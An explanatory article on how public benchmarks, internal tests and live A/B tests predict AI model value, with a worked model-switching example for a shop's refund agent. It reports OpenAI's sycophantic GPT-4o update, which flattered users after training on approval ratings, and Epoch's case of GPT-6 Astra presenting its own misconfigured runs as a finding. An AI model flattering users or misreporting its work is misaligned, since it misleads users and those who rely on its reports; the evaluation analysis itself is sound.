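In practice, developers correct an agent's work and care about how long the whole job takes. METR measured this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools than without, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so someone who saw those scores would probably have expected the tools to save time.

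The developers chose which tasks to enter, which may have affected the result. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one of them describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also left out because they were hard to describe as a neat task. The tools might have helped more with both kinds of work.

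This problem had become severe by the time METR repeated the experiment in August 2025. The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time taken by either group.

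METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. The time records were also unreliable for people who worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks, among other designs.

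Estimates for newer tools are higher, but the evidence for them is weaker. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different groups, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the survey estimates. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

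Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect of coding agents from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good as before and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The later evidence as a whole makes it likely that agents now save many developers time, but a benchmark score can't be converted into a percentage of time saved.

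### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, comes closer to measuring the value of finished work. According to The Decoder, 358 freelancers supplied its 240 projects, which are worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each agent's result with a paid professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

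When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). With 240 projects, Opus's lead over Astra amounts to one project, but Fable's 20-point lead over both is far too large to be luck.

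Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent criticised each result and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. This setup is closer to how companies use agents on real commissions, but it makes the July scores hard to compare with the earliest ones.

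In the same tests, an automated judge ranked the models correctly but got the level of their scores wrong. The Center for AI Safety built the judge because human grading is expensive. It opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The team set the judge's threshold to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones.

| Models | Automation rate, by people | Automation rate, by the judge |
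|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models (used to set the threshold) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did (rank correlation 0.90) and correctly rated the new models as better, but it overstated their automation rates by a factor of two to three. One reason is that it couldn't use the professional software well enough to inspect the work. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

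The index is a benchmark of freelance projects, so an automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. These projects come with a written brief and end with a delivery, while most jobs also involve colleagues, changing plans and responsibility for what happens later.

Other tests of professional work also rank models differently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 kept a slight lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, in which a judge rates the finished work. Mowshowitz prefers Opus for editing and most everyday tasks, and Fable for long or difficult ones. A buyer with mostly everyday work could easily overpay by relying on the Remote Labor Index alone.

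### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI tried something closer to an internal evaluation set when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks, Astra shared first place and Fable 5.1 was slightly behind. Eleven tasks are too few to establish that the two models are equally good at Epoch's work.

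*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the length of the models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An average of 65% does not show that one mistake like this can make the whole piece of work unusable.

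In the test, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the set and now partly automates the job. A better public score has not yet been enough for a model to meet the employee standard on the harder tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it, not even the two that then led the capabilities index.

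### The GPT-4o update that test users liked

Scores on tasks from a team's own product can also fail to predict results in use. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behavior got through the company's tests.

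The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but testing them separately couldn't show their combined effect. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

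Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways:

1. The offline evaluations of ability, behaviour and personality generally looked good. None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
2. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product.
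3. Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the new version of the model because its test results were good, despite a vague sense of unease about it. By Sunday, April 27, early use had shown that this was a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

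OpenAI's A/B test probably measured what it was supposed to measure, since people did prefer the answers. But OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the training reward and was also using them to judge the result. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that counts approval, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The experts' judgement was less precise but more independent of what the model had trained on.

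### Three changes to Claude Code

Three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, and Anthropic's tests went wrong in a different way with each.

Anthropic lowered its default effort setting to medium on March 4, after its tests found slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests were right about the direction of both effects, but they couldn't show whether customers would find the shorter waits worth the worse results, and many didn't. Anthropic added notices and made the switch more visible, but most people stayed on medium effort. It restored the higher default on April 7, after customers said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks.

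A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. An evaluation with only short, uninterrupted sessions would never trigger such a bug, however many tasks it had.

Staff use should have been more likely to reveal the bug, but staff were not using quite the same product as customers. Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment on its internal version, and another change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10. The bug also made the system reprocess more text from scratch, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly.

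Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic instructed it to use at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in its final reply. The original tests missed the harm this did. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, on which the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

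A loss of this size is easy to miss. By the same calculation as for the refund agent, a team needs almost 800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that breaks 6% of them and fixes 3%. Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks its original tests contained. A team that runs many evaluations faces the opposite risk, that one of them is likely to show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two different models showed a drop.

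### What live use adds, and where it misleads

Live use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and it can also show what caused a difference between versions. An A/B test assigns people to versions at random, so if the difference in complaints is larger than chance would explain, the version caused it. An offline test can only suggest that such a difference is likely, even if its rankings match live metrics as closely as Cursor says its own offline rankings do.

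The online shop would need ten weeks of conversations to detect a small drop in complaints, and comparing ratings would take much longer. If customers rate 2% of its 200 conversations a day, each version in an A/B test gets two ratings a day. The team needs about 1,100 ratings per version to have a good chance of telling 80% satisfaction from 75%. Collecting them would take a year and a half, and by then the shop would probably have replaced the model.

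Even a company with many users can be slow to recognise a problem. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes started on different dates and affected different groups of customers, so the decline seemed general and inconsistent.

More data reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove bias in what people report. OpenAI had plenty of ChatGPT ratings and still misread them. A user who gets enthusiastic support from ChatGPT for an impulsive decision may give a thumbs-up that day and regret the decision a month later, after the A/B test has ended.

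Usage figures can mislead too. Most people left Claude Code on medium effort even after Anthropic pointed out the alternative, which on its own would have suggested that they were content. Test participants may also not be typical, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. A company would have a similar problem if its most demanding customers left during an A/B test and it compared satisfaction only among those who stayed.

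### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI added tests to its release process that should catch sycophancy if it returns, but not faults that nobody has identified yet. Its other changes are aimed more at unknown problems. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is expert judgement and an A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to describe known limitations when it announces updates.

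Volunteers in the extra trial phase can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. But they are probably more experienced than the average ChatGPT user, and they may be less likely to ask for the kind of personal advice with which sycophancy does the most harm.

Anthropic's changes fit its three failures fairly closely. It wants more staff to use the exact version customers have, which would have made the memory bug easier to notice. It is also improving its automated code reviewer. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and all the relevant code, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

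Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and measure the effect of each line. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. The gradual release is the measure most likely to have helped with the effort setting, because tests had already shown the loss in quality and only customers could tell Anthropic how much they minded.

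## Choosing a model with public scores and a team's own tests

In this invented example, an online shop has run its refund agent on the same model for a year when a developer announces a new one. According to the announcement, the new model beats the shop's current one by 13 percentage points on a public benchmark of customer service and costs less to run. Any team that builds on someone else's model has to decide whether to switch whenever a new one comes out.

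### Screening by public results

Testing a model properly would take the team several days, so it first checks whether the public results justify the effort. Jarmak recommends asking four questions about any public score:

1. How old are the tasks, compared with the model's training data?
2. How good are the tests at catching wrong answers?
3. Who ran the model, in which harness, and on what kind of work?
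4. What does the same procedure show on the team's own past work?

The age of the material in a task matters, not the date of the benchmark. When the tasks are too old, Jarmak looks for a comparison between the model's scores on public tasks and on unpublished tasks of similar difficulty. The comparison has to cover that specific model, because the gap between the two scores varies widely among models. Jarmak cites a study of question answering in which some of 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. In a study of school arithmetic, the largest drop on new questions was 8 points, and many leading models showed little sign of overfitting.

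Nobody has published such a comparison for the shop's new model, and the benchmark's tasks have been public for two years. The team doesn't know how much to subtract, so it trusts the lead less.

Jarmak judges the tests by the share of earlier passes that also pass stricter tests. One audit of SWE-bench results found 345 patches that had wrongly passed, and correcting those results changed 29 rankings. Jarmak also describes checking graders with an agent that only repeats its instructions. On Jarmak's own benchmark, some graders gave this agent credit, and one gave it full marks because it searched for words that were already in the instructions. The shop can run this check on its own graders in a few minutes.

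The shop's team changes its figure after checking who ran the test. The developer used its own harness at the highest effort setting, which would be too slow for a customer chat. An independent leaderboard that ran both models in one harness at ordinary settings puts the new model 8 points ahead, so the team uses that number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, also recommends reading some of the tasks and noting what they measure. The team does this and finds that most of the tasks concern flights and phone contracts, so the score is only indirect evidence about refunds.

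Some models fail the screening for reasons unrelated to quality. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may be too slow for live conversation, or unsuitable for a company whose data rules require it to run everything on its own machines. The new model has neither problem, but only the shop's own tests can answer Jarmak's last question.

### Testing the new model in the product

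The team now has 250 tasks. It keeps 200 for the final comparison and uses the other 50 to adjust the agent's prompt, which it wrote for the old model. The International Network advises using the same graders and criteria for every model, but says the choice of prompts depends on the purpose of the test. The team adjusts the prompt for each model because the shop needs to know how well each could serve its customers. Using one prompt for both would show what happens if the shop changes only the model.

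The team still runs the old prompt first to see what breaks. Pan and colleagues found that one of the 20 teams they interviewed kept old models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflows. Prompts, harnesses and tests depended on how a particular model behaved. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes instructions that stop working and agents that choose different tools after a switch to a new model, while nobody suspects the model because it scored higher. Neither source shows how common these problems are.

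The shop's prompt tells the agent to confirm the details before acting. The old model asks the customer to confirm once, but the new one asks after every step, and several simulated customers give up. The team tries five new versions of the prompt to fix this, and tries five new versions for the old model too. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure how much work had gone into each model's prompt.

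A disappointing result at this stage may come from the tests rather than the model. The code-review company Qodo first used single-attempt tests, which did not capture the gains of Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, which made the model, Qodo then built agentic tests, in which the model works through many steps, and got a much clearer picture of the progress. Anthropic gives no scores, so the case does not show how large the improvement was.

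The refund team could make the same mistake if all its tasks involved one customer with one order. It should add some harder tasks, including ones the old model always fails, before it sees the new model's results. If it added them afterwards, it might favour tasks that confirm what it already believes.

On the 200 final tasks, the new model passes 16 that the old one fails and fails 20 that the old one passes. Its score is therefore 2 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 3 points by the formula for paired comparisons.

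### Combining the two results

The new model scores 8 points higher on the public benchmark and 2 points lower on the shop's own tasks. The team can't average the two differences, because a point on the public benchmark may be worth more or less than a point on its own tasks. But it has tested six earlier models in the same way. On average, the difference on the shop's tasks was half the public difference, though individual results were typically 5 points away from that estimate. An 8-point public lead therefore suggests a gain of 4 points on the shop's tasks, give or take 5.

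The team now has two estimates of the same quantity, 4 ± 5 and −2 ± 3 (each ± is one standard error). It wants the weighted average with the least uncertainty. Let *w* be the weight on the public estimate. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the average is

*w*² × 5² + (1 − *w*)² × 3²

This is smallest when *w* = 3²/(5² + 3²), or about 0.26. The internal test gets the remaining 74% because it is more precise. For any two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂,

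combined estimate = (*x*₁/*s*₁² + *x*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²)

standard error = 1/√(1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²)

For the shop, the combined estimate is (4/25 − 2/9)/(1/25 + 1/9), or −0.4 points, with a standard error of 2.6. The team would make the same correction for a lucky winner among its own prompts, except that here the score moves towards the public prediction instead of the average. If the errors are normally distributed, the new model has about a 44% chance of being better at the shop's tasks and a 16% chance of being worse by more than 3 points.

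These numbers are approximate. The typical miss of 5 points comes from only six earlier comparisons, so the true value could be 4 or 7. It also includes random error from the earlier local tests. If each of those tests had a standard error of 3 points, the uncertainty in the public prediction itself would be √(25 − 9), or 4 points, and the combined estimate would change sign to +0.2. There would still be no clear winner.

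The errors may not be independent either. If the same language model plays the customer in both the public benchmark and the shop's tests, both may give higher scores to agents that work well with that model. Averaging also makes sense only when the two estimates are reasonably consistent. Here they are 6 points apart, about what their uncertainties would produce by chance. If they were 20 points apart, the team should look for a broken grader or a bad prompt before averaging them.

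### When quality is too close to call

The team could halve the internal test's standard error, to 1.5 points, by expanding the final set from 200 tasks to 800. It would need about 1,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Writing that many is a lot of work for a shop with 200 conversations a day, so the team looks at cost and speed instead.

Suppose the new model costs 6 cents per conversation and the old one 10 cents. Switching would cut model costs by $8 a day. If each failed conversation takes $5 of staff time to sort out, a 0.4-point drop in the pass rate would add 0.8 failures a day and cost $4, so the best estimate is a net saving of $4 a day. That saving disappears if the true drop is more than 0.8 points, which is also about 44% likely. The money is a weak reason to switch, though faster replies might make it worthwhile.

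Jarmak advises including retries and failed attempts in each model's cost, and warns against ranking models by score per dollar, because a cheap model can rank first and still fall below the product's minimum acceptable quality. Some products may have little reason to economise. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly used expensive models, because these cost very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time they saved.

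The $5 figure also depends on failures being equally harmless. That is fair if the 20 newly failed tasks are mostly cases that the agent passed to staff unnecessarily. If they are refunds paid against the rules, each could cost the shop more than a week's savings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation on τ-bench for all the models tested. The study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only slightly. The shop should therefore run each task several times and check the new model's consistency separately from its average score.

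### Releasing the new model gradually

Suppose the new model's failures are mostly harmless and the team decides to try it. For two weeks, it gives the new model a random 20 of the shop's 200 daily conversations, or 280 in all. Before starting, it writes down when it will switch back:

- *Immediately*, if the agent pays more than $100 without approval, or pays two refunds that break the 30-day rule.
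- *After two weeks*, if 22 or more of the 280 conversations have led to a complaint.

At the usual complaint rate of 5%, the team should expect 14 complaints, and the chance of reaching 22 by luck is less than 3%. The rule would catch a doubling of the rate to 10% about 90% of the time, but a rise to 6% only about 12% of the time. As with the shop's other live tests, two weeks are enough to detect a serious problem but not a small one.

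The team compares complaints with the threshold only at the end, because checking every day would make it more likely that they cross it by chance. Staff also read every conversation in which the new model pays out money, to catch refunds that break policy. If neither rule is triggered, the team moves half of the conversations to the new model, then all of them.

Because the team has rewritten the prompt, reversing the switch means restoring both the old prompt and the old model, so the team keeps both until the release is complete. It also adds the new pair of public and local results to its record, which makes the next prediction slightly more reliable.

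No official standard sets these thresholds. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after release, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent".

### How much a public score should count

Microsoft sensibly advises teams to use benchmarks to filter models and their own tests to decide. But it goes too far in arguing that if a benchmark didn't test a team's own use case, "the score carries no information about it". In the same article, Microsoft says a model that scores 30% on SWE-bench probably isn't ready for production, which would not follow if the score carried no information. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together.

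Those tests have to be large enough, though. Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten scenarios, which can reveal a broken workflow but are too few to rank two good models.

How much weight a public score should get depends on how well leads in public scores have predicted the team's own results, and on how precise the team's test is. The table applies the formula to teams with different evidence, each with a predicted gain of 4 points and a measured loss of 2.

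| Team's evidence | Public prediction | Internal test | Weight on public prediction | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks (the shop) | 4 ± 5 | −2 ± 3 | 26% | −0.4 ± 2.6 |
| 50 tasks | 4 ± 5 | −2 ± 6 | 59% | 1.5 ± 3.8 |
| 800 tasks | 4 ± 5 | −2 ± 1.5 | 8% | −1.5 ± 1.4 |
| 200 tasks, but public leads have predicted poorly | 4 ± 10 | −2 ± 3 | 8% | −1.5 ± 2.9 |

Official guidance also gives public benchmarks a limited role. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guideline, published in January 2026, for people who develop, deploy or evaluate AI systems. It says benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft describes benchmarks as best suited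 to structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less suited to subjective or changing work. Under the draft, evaluators should also state whether a benchmark measures their goal directly or is a proxy for it, and report the uncertainty of scores.

The International Network's guidance, published in July, recommends automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. A product team can't treat it as a complete procedure, because it is written for outside evaluators and leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

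A small team with no data of its own has to rely mostly on public scores. It can write a few artificial cases, as Candelon and colleagues suggest when real data is scarce, to check that nothing obvious breaks. If it is choosing its first model, it can reasonably take the best one it can afford. If it already has a working agent, a small lead in public scores is a poor reason to switch models, because the team has no good way to find out what the switch has broken.

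A regulated buyer needs evidence about rare, serious failures, which an average score doesn't provide. Suppose a bank must show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a certain error in fewer than one case in 1,000. Even if the agent never makes the error, the bank needs about 3,000 independent trials, because an agent with a 1-in-1,000 error rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A public score can help the bank reject a model but can't justify approving one. Jarmak cites a lending practitioner whose model ranked near the 90th percentile in general reasoning but failed basic mortgage-underwriting tasks. The account comes from one team and gives no failure rates, but the bank has to rule out this kind of mistake.

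How strictly a team should test an agent also depends on how much human supervision it has. Researchers at Princeton University note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone. The refund agent acts alone on payments up to $100, so it needs stricter testing than one that only drafts replies for staff.

The US government is preparing to use both kinds of evidence when it buys AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announces an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, to develop assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says the work will include choosing and interpreting benchmarks, as well as hands-on tests in real federal workflows. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)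 presents a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, starting from their objectives.

In July, NIST also launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Scores on unpublished data should be less vulnerable to leaks, but a buyer would still need to check how well they predict results on its own work.

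A large company can give public scores very little weight once it has chosen which models to test. Cursor built its own benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's interview with Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evaluations. Schmidt's team uses Claude Fable 5 for the hardest problems and faster, lighter models for routine work. The refund shop could similarly give simple requests to the cheaper model and disputed ones to the old model, provided that it tests each model on the requests that model would receive.
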